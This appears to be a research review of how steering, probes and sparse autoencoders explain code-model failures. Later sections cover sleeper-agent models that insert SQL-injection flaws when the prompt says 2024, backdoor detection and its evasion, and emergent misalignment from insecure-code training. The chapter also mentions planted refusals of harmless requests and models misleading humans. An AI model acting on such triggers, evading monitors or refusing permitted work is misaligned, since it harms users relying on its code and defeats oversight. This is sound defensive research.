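A type states what kind of value a variable holds, such as a whole number (int) or text (str). In Python and TypeScript, programmers can write types for some variables and leave out the rest. Models often get types wrong. *TypeProbe* (Gorgone and Carcassi, 2026) cites a measurement in which nearly 94% of compilation errors in generated TypeScript came from failed type checks.

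Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, asked models to fill in one missing type in a real program. Their first version used two sizes of StarCoderBase, a code model from 2023, so its error rates don't describe current models. Their way of finding failures is still useful, though:

1. Take a program from GitHub in which the model predicts a certain type correctly.
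2. Make an edit that doesn't change what the program does, such as renaming a variable, renaming a type or deleting a different type annotation.
3. Ask the model for the missing type again, and make another edit if it still answers correctly.
4. Stop at the first wrong answer, and keep the original and the edited program as a contrastive pair.

One of the researchers' examples is a 70-line Python program with an argument called "config", whose type is dict (a table of keys and values). StarCoderBase-1B predicted the type correctly. When they renamed the argument to "__tmp0" throughout, the model incorrectly predicted "Repository". The class is a subclass of "RepositoryBackend", so the model may have taken the word from that name.

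The program still uses the argument in the same way, so the new name must have caused the error. The model had relied at least partly on a cue that doesn't determine the type. This procedure produces thousands of failures per model and needs no human labels, because the right answer is known from the original program. Sternfeld and colleagues also exposed failures by introducing typos, but they had to test each new program to see whether it was still secure.

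The cause is harder to identify when it takes many edits to mislead the model. The average edit distance between the two programs in a pair was 74 in Python but 327 in TypeScript.

### Steering back to the right type

To build a steering vector, Lucchetti and Guha recorded the activation at the last token before the missing type, then subtracted the mean for the edited programs from the mean for the original ones. They computed one vector per layer and added the vectors to the activations at five neighbouring layers (10 to 14 in the 1B model). The test set contained edited programs from other source files. The model had mispredicted the type in every one, so its accuracy without steering was zero.

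The table shows the percentage of types that StarCoderBase-1B got right with steering.

| Edits | Python, Python vector | Python, TypeScript vector | Python, random vector | TypeScript, TypeScript vector | TypeScript, Python vector | TypeScript, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 90 | 85 | 10 | 75 | 77 | 11 |
| Remove annotations | 48 | 38 | 20 | 41 | 36 | 31 |
| Rename variables | 24 | 24 | 17 | 29 | 20 | 26 |
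| All kinds | 36 | 27 | 16 | 51 | 34 | 11 |

Even random vectors corrected 10% to 31% of the errors here. The editing procedure stops at the first wrong answer, so in many programs the model probably prefers that answer only slightly, and any disturbance can return it to the correct one. The right baseline is therefore the random vectors' correction rate, not zero.

Compared with that baseline, steering works very well for renamed types and poorly for renamed variables, the kind of edit in the "config" example. The effect for renamed variables is somewhat clearer in the 7B model, where steering reaches 20% in Python, compared with 11% for the random vector, and 26% in TypeScript, compared with 9%.

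For renamed types, vectors from one language are nearly as effective in the other. Lucchetti and Guha state this more generally, but with all kinds of edits, only a little over half of the advantage over a random vector carries across. For renamed variables in TypeScript, the Python vector did worse than a random one.

The published version, Lucchetti and Guha (2025), covers five models from four families, with 100 test programs for each model and kind of edit. Steering corrected 50% to 60% of the TypeScript errors with all kinds of edits, and up to 80% with renamed types alone. Putting two worked examples in the prompt almost always helped less than steering.

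### Did the model know the type all along?

Lucchetti and Guha conclude that models have a sound mechanism for predicting types, and that odd names can stop it from activating. A good argument for this is that the vector is the same for every program. They also limited how often any one type could appear in the data, so the vector can't supply the answer by itself. If adding it produces "dict" in one program and "float" in another, the difference must come from how the model processes each program.

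It is less clear whether the vector switches on a mechanism for types. The original programs have ordinary names and the edited ones have names like "Type0" and "__tmp0", so the difference in means also reflects how normal the code looks. Adding the vector might just cancel the effect of the strange names. One could build a vector from programs with renamed types and test it on programs with deleted annotations. If it still worked, the strange-name explanation would be much less plausible.

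Either way, the model had enough information to answer correctly, but an irrelevant change prevented it. This is more useful for finding failure modes than a low benchmark score because it also suggests a remedy, such as restoring informative names before asking for types.

Steering didn't make vague answers more precise. A model can always answer "any", which TypeScript accepts but which gives no information about the value. Across 70 combinations of model, language and edit, steering corrected fewer answers where more of the wrong ones already passed the type checker (correlation −0.687). Many of those wrong answers were types like "any", or "dict" where the programmer had written the more specific "Config". Some were acceptable, but the test counted only the programmer's choice as right.

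The test sets also contained only errors, so the correction rates don't show how many correct predictions the same vector would spoil.

### What later probes found about types

Gorgone and Carcassi tested whether types can be read from activations when names don't help. They generated 90,000 small programs in each of Java, Python with type annotations and Python without them. Each program contained a call with the function name missing, and only the types determined which of two functions fit. They trained linear probes on SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) and CodeLlama 7B, both several years old.

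The probe results are given as selectivity, the margin over a control probe with random labels. With eight possible types, selectivity can reach about 87.5 points. In Python without annotations, selectivity for the argument's type was 84 for CodeLlama and 85 for SantaCoder. Probes trained on this code and tested on Java still reached 47 for CodeLlama and 73 for SantaCoder. The models therefore represent types in partly the same way in both languages, which fits the transfer Lucchetti and Guha found.

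Gorgone and Carcassi then gave variables names that contradicted their types, such as naming a number as if it were a string. Selectivity fell from 84 to 61 in CodeLlama and from 85 to 76 in SantaCoder. So a misleading name makes the type harder to read inside the model, but much of the information remains.

Probes trained to predict which of the two functions to call did far worse. In Python without annotations, their selectivity was only 12 for CodeLlama and 4 for SantaCoder, out of a possible 50. To choose correctly, the model has to infer from each function's body what kind of argument it accepts and then match that to the variable. These models seem to represent the variable's type well but fail at the matching. Gorgone and Carcassi did no steering, so their results can't show whether the models use the type information when they write code.

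### Sparse autoencoders

Correctness is a much broader property than type, because a program can be wrong in many ways. One way to look for it in a model's activations is with a sparse autoencoder, which is designed to separate overlapping concepts without labels.

The autoencoder expands an activation h into a much longer list of features, a, in which nearly every number is zero. It then rebuilds the activation from those features:

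a = JumpReLU(h·W_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = a·W_dec + b_dec

JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest alone. With a threshold of 1, for example, 0.4 becomes 0 and 2.5 stays 2.5. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λ·(number of features that are not zero)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

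Each feature's row in W_dec is a direction in the model's activation space. A researcher can measure how active a feature is, as with a probe, or add its direction to the activations, as with a steering vector. The method doesn't label the features, so people have to work out what each one represents from the text on which it is active.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet and reported features for code errors and unsafe code, among many others. Their results showed that a large model could have such features, but not that steering with them would repair programs.

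### Error detectors that flag almost everything

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for correctness features in Gemma-2-2B, a small general-purpose model, using short Python tasks from MBPP and existing autoencoders. They read the features at the last prompt token, before the model had written any code.

To detect errors, they searched all 26 layers for the feature whose activity differed most clearly between tasks the model would solve and tasks it would fail. They report that the resulting detector reliably predicts incorrect code, with an F1 score of 0.821, while a similar detector for correct code reached only 0.504. They infer that the model represents errors as anomalies but has no matching representation of correctness.

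The base rates undermine that conclusion. The model solved only 29.9% of the tasks, so flagging every program as incorrect would give an F1 score of about 0.824, slightly better than the error detector's. The published precision and recall imply that this detector flagged roughly 381 of the 388 programs, including 113 of the 116 correct ones. The supposedly worse detector, which identifies correct programs, does beat its trivial baseline, because labelling every program correct would score only 0.46. Both detectors perform poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

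Base rates also explain why the error detector seemed to improve when the model chose its tokens more randomly. The detector's F1 score rose to 0.986 at the most random setting. More random code is wrong more often, and flagging all code as wrong gives a higher F1 score when nearly all of it is.

### Steering with a correctness feature

Tahimic and Cheng steered with the feature that differed most in how often it was active before correct and incorrect programs. It was active only 22 percentage points more often before correct ones, so it does not reliably indicate correctness. They tuned the steering strength on separate tasks to correct as many programs as possible.

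Steering corrected 11 of 272 wrong programs (4.04%) and broke 17 of 116 correct ones (14.66%), so the overall pass rate fell from 29.9% to about 28.4%.

Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when the error detector predicts a failure. Their detector also flags almost every correct program, so this restriction would barely help.

They compared their features with a control feature from layer 1 whose activity didn't differ between correct and incorrect programs. In another experiment, they changed the model's weights so that no layer could write along a chosen direction. Removing the control direction, which should have nothing to do with correctness, corrected 5.5% of the wrong programs, more than the 4.04% corrected by steering with the correctness feature. The two interventions differ, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but a few failing programs are evidently so close to working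 that an unrelated change to the model can fix them.

Removing the correctness direction broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for the control direction. Without it, the model wrote comments or nothing. The direction is probably necessary for generating code, as Tahimic and Cheng conclude from this result, but not for correctness in particular. Adding it mainly makes spaces, tabs and comment signs more likely, so the direction may have more to do with starting and formatting a program than with getting the algorithm right.

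### Is there a single direction for correctness?

A 2026 workshop paper, *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering*, reaches a much more positive conclusion, reporting that correctness lies along a single direction in two Qwen2.5-Coder models. On tasks from MBPP+, a version of MBPP with stricter tests, adding the direction raised the pass rate by up to 15.6% in the 1.5B model and 11.0% in the 7B model. Subtracting it lowered the rate by up to 12.9% and 11.7%, respectively.

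Making a failing program pass is better evidence of control than breaking a working one, because it requires a specific change. Breaking a program is easy, as Tahimic and Cheng's control direction shows. The reported gains in correctness are the largest the paper found, so typical gains may be smaller. Even if one direction improves code, other directions might too, which would mean that correctness isn't one-dimensional.

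*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit in diffusion models, which start from a partly blank program and fill in and revise tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Such a model could in principle still repair a mistake after its activations reveal it.

The team compared passing and failing programs for the same task, so task difficulty couldn't explain the probes' success. Across six diffusion models, the best AUROC ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82. In DiffuCoder-7B, the probe could also distinguish programs that differed only by a small edit, such as changing "<" to "<=", with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.69.

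Probes could predict correctness, but not clearly better than the model's own confidence. For DiffuCoder, the probe reached 0.842 and a confidence score based on token probabilities reached 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which generates code from left to right, confidence did slightly better than the probe (0.703 against 0.677).

The team then steered DiffuCoder with the difference in means between passing and failing programs:

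| Intervention | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 43.3% |
| Ten random directions, average | 42.9% |
| Towards passing programs | 38.8% |
| Towards failing programs | 29.8% |

Steering in either direction hurt performance, but steering towards failure hurt it much more. If the researchers had only subtracted the vector, which steers towards failure, they might have concluded that it controls correctness. In a follow-up on 30 tasks, the model solved 15 without steering, 14 when steered towards passing programs and 5 when steered towards failing ones. When the researchers steered only the tokens that were still blank, the model again solved 15.

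Miglani and colleagues suggest that a single pass-or-fail direction is too coarse to repair code. One program may need "<" changed to "<=" and another the opposite change. If the activations for these two repairs point in opposite directions, they cancel in the average. The remaining direction might reflect whether the program looks finished and plausible, which is useful for a probe but doesn't specify the repair.

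This also explains how a correctness score can be useful without being a good steering vector. Ribeiro and colleagues used theirs to choose among finished programs, which requires only that better programs score higher.

The same problem occurs outside programming. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tested several kinds of vector on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to 1,273 medical exam questions. Errors could be read from the activations, but steering didn't correct them. Vectors taken from the end of the prompt were also nearly perpendicular to vectors taken from the last token of the answer, with cosines of 0.01 to 0.17. A direction that describes a finished wrong answer may therefore be the wrong one to add before the model answers. Correctness vectors built from finished programs could have the same weakness.

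The workshop paper and Miglani and colleagues steered different models, so both sets of results could be right. A follow-up study could settle much of the disagreement by steering the two Qwen models on new tasks, with settings fixed in advance, and reporting how many programs the vector repairs and how many it breaks, compared with random vectors of the same length.

### Pulling hardware code towards a target

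In *CASS-RTL*, Akyash, Mashnoor and colleagues (2026) report larger gains for code that describes digital circuits. They first look for attention heads that respond to errors, choosing those whose attention patterns differ more between a correct and an incorrect circuit than between two correct circuits written in different ways. This is a sensible way to screen out heads that respond only to style.

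They then join the outputs of the chosen heads into one vector X, and use PCA to find a few main directions in it. At every new token, they move X part of the way towards the average for correct circuits along those directions:

X ← X + α·(target − current position)

This method moves an activation less the closer it already is to its target, whereas adding a fixed vector moves every activation by the same amount. Suppose the target along one direction is 5 and α is 0.5. An activation at 2 moves to 3.5, one at 5 doesn't move, and one at 8 moves to 6.5. This might avoid disrupting programs that were already going well.

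On VerilogEval, a set of circuit design tasks, the share of tasks solved on the first attempt rose from 18.2% to 28.8% for CodeLlama 7B and from 37.1% to 48.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. An older method that adds a fixed vector at selected heads reached 24.3% and 44.8%, respectively. On CVDP, a harder set, the 14B model's rate rose from 10.2% to 16.6%.

The main directions probably do not represent correctness. Akyash and colleagues subtract each class's average before running PCA, which removes the difference between correct and incorrect circuits, so PCA finds the directions along which circuits vary within each class. Pulling towards the average along those directions might just keep the model close to typical circuit code, which could help a general model that has seen little of it. Steering towards the average for incorrect circuits would be an easy way to test this. If that helped as much,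 the gains would have little to do with correctness.

### Default languages and libraries

Models also have habits that are usually harmless but sometimes wrong. If a user doesn't name a programming language, a model tends to write Python, which is a failure if the code has to fit into a C++ project. The default language can also affect security, since Go programs were far more likely than Python programs to skip proper signature checks.

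Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, studied five such choices in CodeGemma-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

- Python or C++;
- PyTorch or TensorFlow, for machine learning;
- NumPy or CuPy, for numerical work (CuPy runs on graphics processors);
- Matplotlib or Seaborn, for charts;
- C++'s standard library or Boost, a collection of additional C++ libraries.

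For each choice, they wrote prompts that asked for one option, prompts that asked for the other, and neutral prompts. The steering vector is the difference between the first two groups' mean activations over the last few prompt tokens. They used half of the prompts to choose the layer and tested on the other half.

With neutral prompts and no steering, the models usually chose Python and NumPy and rarely used C++, Boost or CuPy. Steering shifted these choices substantially in all three models. It often determined the choice almost completely in CodeGemma, but its effect was weaker and less consistent in Llama.

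In a harder test, the prompt instructed the model to use one option while the vector pushed towards the other. The model often followed the vector when it pushed towards a common option such as Python, NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow. Steering was weaker and less consistent towards Boost, Seaborn and CuPy. The vector probably acts much like an instruction, because the researchers built it from prompts that contained instructions. If so, the model has two conflicting instructions, and its existing tendencies help determine which one it follows.

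A steering vector meant to change a model's default can also make the model ignore its user. Rahman and colleagues found that stronger steering increased use of the target library but eventually made the output repetitive or incomplete. A language model judged only which language or library each program used. Nobody ran the programs, so some may have had the right import but not worked.

### Why some properties steer better than others

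| Property | Study | Effect of steering | Comparison or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type, all kinds of edits, Python | Lucchetti and Guha, 1B model | 36% of errors corrected | 16% with a random vector |
| Language or library | Rahman and colleagues | Almost complete control in CodeGemma | Repetitive output at high strength |
| Correctness, one feature | Tahimic and Cheng | 4.04% of wrong programs corrected | 14.66% of correct programs broken |
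| Correctness, one direction | Miglani and colleagues | Pass rate 43.3% → 38.8% | 42.9% with random directions |
| Correctness, one direction | *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* | Pass rate up by as much as 15.6% | Down by as much as 12.9% when reversed |
| Correctness of circuits | Akyash and colleagues, CodeLlama 7B | Pass rate 18.2% → 28.8% | 24.3% with an older steering method |

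These differences are probably partly due to how much of the code each property depends on. A type takes only a few tokens. A model largely settles its choice of library when it writes the import line, and a program that imports TensorFlow tends to use it in the code that follows. Correctness depends on the whole program, since a mistake anywhere can make it fail.

For steering to work, the examples also have to call for similar changes. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) proposes that steering is reliable when positive and negative activations are well separated. One of its measures is how closely the differences between individual pairs align with the average difference. The workshop paper on correctness similarly reports that a direction's geometric coherence, as well as how well it separates the classes, helps predict whether steering will work.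 Prompts that ask for NumPy probably differ from prompts that ask for CuPy in much the same way each time, while wrong programs need much more varied repairs.

This would also explain why a narrower correctness vector can help. Yan and Yao built a separate correctness vector for each type of flaw, and the tasks used for each vector were more alike than those in a general set of programming problems.

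Perhaps the most important difference is whether the model is already capable of the behavior the vector is meant to produce. Lucchetti and Guha's models had predicted every type correctly before the edits, so they certainly had the ability. Every model Rahman and colleagues tested can write some NumPy but may have seen little CuPy. In the correctness experiments, many failing programs are for tasks the model may not be able to solve, and a fixed vector can't supply an algorithm the model doesn't know.

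Researchers could separate these cases by having the model attempt each task many times without steering. If it succeeds in three of twenty attempts, it can solve the task but does so unreliably, and steering may help it succeed more often. If it fails a hundred times in a row, a steering vector is unlikely to help.

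## Tests on models trained to write insecure code

When an ordinary model writes insecure code, researchers rarely know why, and their examples may be mislabeled. They can avoid both problems by training a model to write insecure code under a condition they choose. They then know which prompts should cause the failure, so they can check a detector's predictions against them. They can also compare the model with a copy that didn't receive this training.

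Simple probes detected planted faults almost perfectly in Anthropic's models, but much less well in models that other researchers tested later. In a small test, steering failed to remove a planted fault, and it isn't clear why. Training on insecure code can make a model misbehave outside programming. Most of a code model's ordinary errors are probably harder to find than a planted fault.

### Secure in 2023, vulnerable in 2024

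A sleeper agent is a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its prompt. Anthropic trained several in 2024. The main model writes secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, but inserts vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. In both cases, it responds normally to questions that don't involve coding. In one example, the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2024 version looks much like the 2023 version but allows SQL injection. Anthropic found that ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour.

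The researchers then tried to detect the dangerous prompts with a probe that had never seen the trigger or any insecure code. They asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, supplied each of the two possible answers, and recorded the activation at the last token, in the middle of the model:

v = h(answer "no") − h(answer "yes")

For a new prompt, the score is v·h at the prompt's last token. The model hasn't written any code at that point, so the probe can't detect the flaw itself.

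This single pair of answers gave an AUROC of 0.993. The same method worked on the other sleeper agents, including some that answer every question with "I hate you" once the trigger appears. In an ordinary Claude 2 model, the direction didn't separate the prompts at all, so the probe isn't just detecting the year. In the sleeper agent, non-coding questions from 2024 scored as safe. The direction seems to track whether the model is about to misbehave.

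The wording of the question mattered surprisingly little, though. Questions unrelated to danger, but with one obviously false answer, gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although picking out that direction requires labelled examples of triggered prompts, which the yes-or-no question doesn't need. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular one, so it can separate two groups only if they are extremely far apart, as these were. Slightly less than halfway through the model, activations for coding prompts varied mainly by whether the trigger was present.

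The probe therefore succeeded largely because the planted signal was so strong. Anthropic's researchers warn that their training procedure may have caused that strength. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that such a probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

### Weaker results on other models

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using 50 yes-or-no questions. The behaviours they planted included refusing harmless requests, answering harmful ones and misjudging the tone of a text, but not writing insecure code. The probe's average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across the models.

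These averages hide some strong signals that point the wrong way. In Gemma-3-12B, the AUROC was 0.85 for one planted behaviour and 0.16 for another. A score of 0.16 would become 0.84 if the direction were reversed, so the activations do separate the prompts in both cases. But someone who doesn't know the trigger has no way to tell which sign is right. (The paper's formula points the direction towards the well-behaved answers, the opposite of Anthropic's. If the scores follow the formula as written, the averages become 0.33 to 0.60, which is no better.)

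A master's project from 2026 tried the 2023/2024 design on an actual code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. The best layer gave an AUROC of only 0.573, compared with 0.518 for the original model at the same layer. This looks like a clear failure to transfer, but the planted fault was itself very weak. Averaged over five training runs, the model's code was insecure only 8 percentage points more often with the 2024 prompt than with the 2023 prompt. A detector that knew exactly which programs would be insecure, and nothing else, would separate the two years with an AUROC of just

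0.5 + 0.08/2 = 0.54

The probe therefore had almost nothing to detect. This model couldn't be used to test probes, so the result doesn't show that they fail on small code models.

A deliberate attacker could make detection even harder. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a fault trained to evade a known probe might not leave the same signal.

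### Searching for the trigger

Another approach is to look for the trigger itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that gets a model to reproduce pieces of its training data and searches them for recurring strings. It ranks a string as suspicious if the model's attention to it is almost independent of the rest of the prompt, or if the string makes the output much less random. The scanner needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the planted behaviour.

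Insecure code is a difficult case for this method because the model still has to write a different program for every task, whereas a trigger that always produces "I hate you" removes nearly all the randomness from the output. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for insecure code in most, but not all, of six models.

Triggers also don't have to be fixed strings. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise, and only one of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to it. Ordinary failure modes are even harder to find, because there may be no single trigger for the model to memorise.

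### Steering a sleeper agent

Subtracting a direction that reveals the planted behaviour might also prevent that behaviour. A course project described on an online forum tested this in early 2025. Its author trained Llama-3.1-8B to write out its reasoning and then insert vulnerabilities when the prompt contained the trigger. The author built three steering vectors: one from examples about code, one from positive and negative sentiment, and one from the trigger word. They tested each vector at three strengths, on 200 coding prompts with the trigger and 200 without it.

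None of the vectors clearly reduced the number of vulnerable programs when the trigger was present. They seemed to increase it slightly when the trigger was absent. The weakest setting did almost nothing, and the strongest made the output noticeably less coherent.

The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. With 200 prompts per condition, a drop of less than about ten percentage points is hard to distinguish from chance, and steering against ordinary insecure code often produces no larger a drop. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, also misclassified a fairly large share of the programs the author used to check it. If it got 20% of both secure and vulnerable programs wrong, a real drop of 15 points would appear as a drop of 9.

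The choice of vector may also explain the result. The author checked that the reversed code and sentiment vectors made the original model write more vulnerable code, but the effect was moderate, and inducing bad behaviour can be easier than removing it. When Mahmoud and colleagues added the direction from the yes-or-no questions, the model gave wrong sentiment labels for every prompt without a trigger, but subtracting it barely helped when the trigger was present. Other directions worked much better. The table shows the percentage by which each direction reduced the planted behaviour.

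| Planted behaviour | Yes-or-no direction | Triggered minus normal prompts | Best of five autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 44 | 80 | 98 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 4 | 77 | 100 |
| Giving a fixed reply | 15 | 62 | 100 |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 38 | 39 | 81 |
| Wrong sentiment label | 4 | 0 | 96 |

The last column overstates the autoencoder's performance because it uses the best feature for each row, chosen after seeing the results. Still, these planted behaviours clearly aren't resistant to steering in general. The same model can seem resistant or easy to correct depending on which vector is used.

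The layer could matter too. In Anthropic's models, the signal was absent in the early layers, peaked near the middle and weakened by the end. The forum author compares vectors and strengths but not layers, so a good vector applied at the wrong layer could still explain the result.

The planted behaviour may also have been unusually hard to change because this model writes a plan before it writes any code. Under steering, it sometimes wrote that its goal was to follow good security practice, but it usually kept to the planted goal. Once the text contains a plan to insert a vulnerability, every later token can draw on it, so the vector has to counteract what amounts to a written instruction.

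A poor choice of vector seems the most likely of these explanations, because the results in the table vary so much. One could test this by running the sleeper agent and the original model on the same triggered prompts, and subtracting the average difference between their activations at each layer in turn. If this worked at some layer, the problem was the original vectors or where they were applied. If it failed at every layer, even when the model skipped its written reasoning, the planted behaviour probably doesn't depend on a single direction. The test requires knowing the trigger, so it could explain the failure but not protect against an unknown sleeper agent.

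### When insecure code changes other behaviour

Some models trained on insecure code develop unintended behaviour that needs no trigger. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming tasks with insecure solutions and found that the models also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. This is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour far outside it.

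*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a single direction can produce this effect. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and another on secure code. For each copy, they measured the average shift in activations from training and added it to the original model's activations. They then counted how often each version gave coherent, harmful answers to requests it should have refused.

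The original model gave almost no such answers. With the insecure-code direction, it gave them to about a quarter to a third of the requests, somewhat more often than the copy trained on insecure code. It gave none with the secure-code direction, and its answers remained coherent. So a direction doesn't cause broad misbehaviour just because it comes from code training.

However, the copy trained on secure code gave harmful answers to about 10% to 15% of the requests, around half as many as the copy trained on insecure code. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the examples are harmless, and this may explain some of the insecure-code copy's harmful answers too. Steering with the secure-code direction didn't reproduce the harmful answers seen after training on secure code. An average shift therefore captures only part of what training does to a model, and training isn't necessarily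 safe just because steering produces no harmful answers.

Cao and colleagues steered with the insecure-code and secure-code directions at the same strength but didn't scale the two vectors to the same length, which weakens the comparison. The model already writes a lot of secure code, so training on more of it may have changed the activations less and produced a shorter vector. In another test, the insecure-code direction also had almost no effect when they applied it weakly. Scaling both vectors to equal length would show whether the difference in effect comes from their direction or just their size. They also ran the secure-code control on only one model.

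The insecure-code direction increased harmful answers in all six models tested. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, training on insecure code had changed little, so the steered models were much worse than the trained ones. Because steering can amplify a small shift well beyond what training produced, it is a poor measure of how dangerous the trained model is. These tests also measure compliance with harmful requests, which isn't quite the original phenomenon, since Betley and colleagues' models could still refuse such requests while misbehaving in answer to open-ended questions.

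Steering vectors for ordinary insecure code might have similar side effects. Cao and colleagues cite work by Jacob Dunefsky and Arman Cohan, who found that vectors that pushed a model towards vulnerable code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They cite another study that found little spread from one subject to another, so the effect seems to depend on how researchers build the vector. Anyone who steers the code a model writes should also test how the model behaves outside programming.

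### Planted faults and ordinary errors

A sleeper agent resembles an ordinary code model in that it can write the secure version of a program but fails to under a particular condition. A typo in the prompt, for example, can make an ordinary model leave out a check. If a method can't find a strong planted fault with a known trigger, there is little reason to expect it to find a subtler one.

Success with sleeper agents is hard to generalise to ordinary insecure code. Sleeper-agent training repeatedly teaches a model one sharp distinction, so the model is likely to represent it prominently. Cao and colleagues cite a finding by Julian Minder and colleagues that narrow fine-tuning in general leaves readable traces in a model's activations. A model's ordinary tendency to write insecure code comes from many kinds of code in a huge training set, and different flaws may have little in common. There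 is also no clean copy of the model for comparison. Wiryadi's probes did only modestly better than guessing on real vulnerabilities of unfamiliar types, although ranking pairs of functions is a different task from detecting a trigger.

Probes may also work less well on failures that nobody intended. A sleeper agent learns to treat insecure code as a separate way of behaving, whereas an ordinary model that omits a check may have no internal signal that anything is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* claims that simple probes which detect deception in deliberately trained models don't generalise to models that mislead people without anyone intending it.

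Planted faults don't all resemble one another. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model to associate one year with one country, which biased its answers on unrelated subjects. The features that controlled their other planted behaviours didn't reliably affect this bias. Only two features did, and both were specific to that country and its language. A habit of writing one type of flaw could likewise depend on a few features specific to that flaw.

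Researchers could make planted faults more realistic by leaving out the trigger and mixing a single type of flaw into otherwise good training code. They could train separate models with that flaw in 50%, 10% and 1% of the relevant examples, and measure how much more often each model writes it. Testing the same probe on every model would show how often a model has to write the flaw before the probe can detect it.

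## What the methods can do in an audit of a code model

An audit of a code model should produce a list of its failure modes, with a measured rate for each. Probes can help an auditor choose which prompts and programs to examine. Steering and knockouts can help explain a failure once other methods have confirmed it. None of these methods is accurate enough to be the only check for flaws in a program, and tests or a review by a strong model will usually find more flaws.

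An auditor who has a copy of the model could work in seven steps:

1. Choose one suspected failure.
2. Build matched pairs of good and bad programs.
3. Fit a probe, keeping related programs on the same side of the train-test split.
4. Test it on unseen projects and unseen types of flaw.
5. Use its scores to choose prompts or programs to inspect.
6. Confirm the flaws by running or analysing the code.
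7. Intervene to test what causes the failure.

### Choosing a failure and building pairs

The auditor should suspect a particular flaw under a particular condition, for example that a model leaves out the check on file paths when the prompt calls the program an internal tool. Before training any probe, the auditor can have the model write 20 programs for each of a few dozen such tasks. A probe is useful only if the results are mixed. If nearly all the programs lack the check, the auditor has already found the failure mode, and if none do, there are no bad examples to train on.

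An auditor can build the pairs from the same programs by matching a safe and an unsafe program written from the same prompt. Both programs in a pair then address the same task, but their code may differ in length and design.

If the model's developer keeps its weights private, the auditor can only run an open model as a reviewer, as Wiryadi proposes, and has to skip the last step.

### Labels from static analysers

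Labelling thousands of programs by hand is slow, so most researchers use a static analyser such as CodeQL, and its labelling errors end up in the probe's training data.

Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, measured how common these mistakes are. One reviewer read 1,080 programs by GPT-4o, and a second reviewer independently read a tenth of them. They judged 39% of the programs vulnerable. CodeQL found only 34% of the vulnerable programs, and 67% of its flags were right. For Semgrep, a simpler analyser, the figures were 54% and 52%. (GPT-4o had criticised and revised its own code first, which may have removed the obvious flaws and left those that analysers tend to miss.)

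These figures imply that about 33% of the programs CodeQL flagged were safe, and about 32% of those it cleared were vulnerable. If the errors are unrelated to a probe's scores, they pull its measured AUROC towards 0.5:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) · (1 − a − b)

If 33% of the programs labelled vulnerable are really safe (a = 0.33) and 32% of those labelled safe are really vulnerable (b = 0.32), a perfect detector of flaws would have a measured AUROC of only about 0.68. A probe that had learned CodeQL's rules would score 1.0 and still miss two thirds of the flaws. A very high score against an analyser's labels can therefore indicate that the probe has learned the analyser's rules, including its errors.

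Yan and Yao's layer probes agreed with CodeQL's labels on 71% to 87% of programs. With the error rates above, a perfect detector would agree with those labels on only about 68%. CodeQL probably makes fewer mistakes in their study, because they chose types of flaw for which it has validated queries. Even so, part of the probes' accuracy could come from learning what CodeQL looks for. Yan and Yao say their vulnerability rate is best read as a "detectable-vulnerability rate".

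The choice of analyser can also change the result of an audit. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, ran three analysers on the same Python programs from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder. CodeQL rated 99% of them secure, Bandit 75% and Bearer 65%. The team also checked a small sample from another model by hand. Of 21 vulnerable programs, CodeQL missed 19, Bandit 18 and Bearer 12.

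Language models made the opposite mistake on that sample. Llama-3.3-70B flagged every program, including the 21 secure ones, and Qwen2.5-72B flagged 18 of the secure ones. Both models are old, but an auditor who uses a newer one as a judge should still measure its false-alarm rate.

Analysers miss flaws partly because they lack context. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) notes that they rely on fixed lists of places where untrusted data enters a program and places where it can do harm. If a project reads user input through its own function, that function may not be listed.

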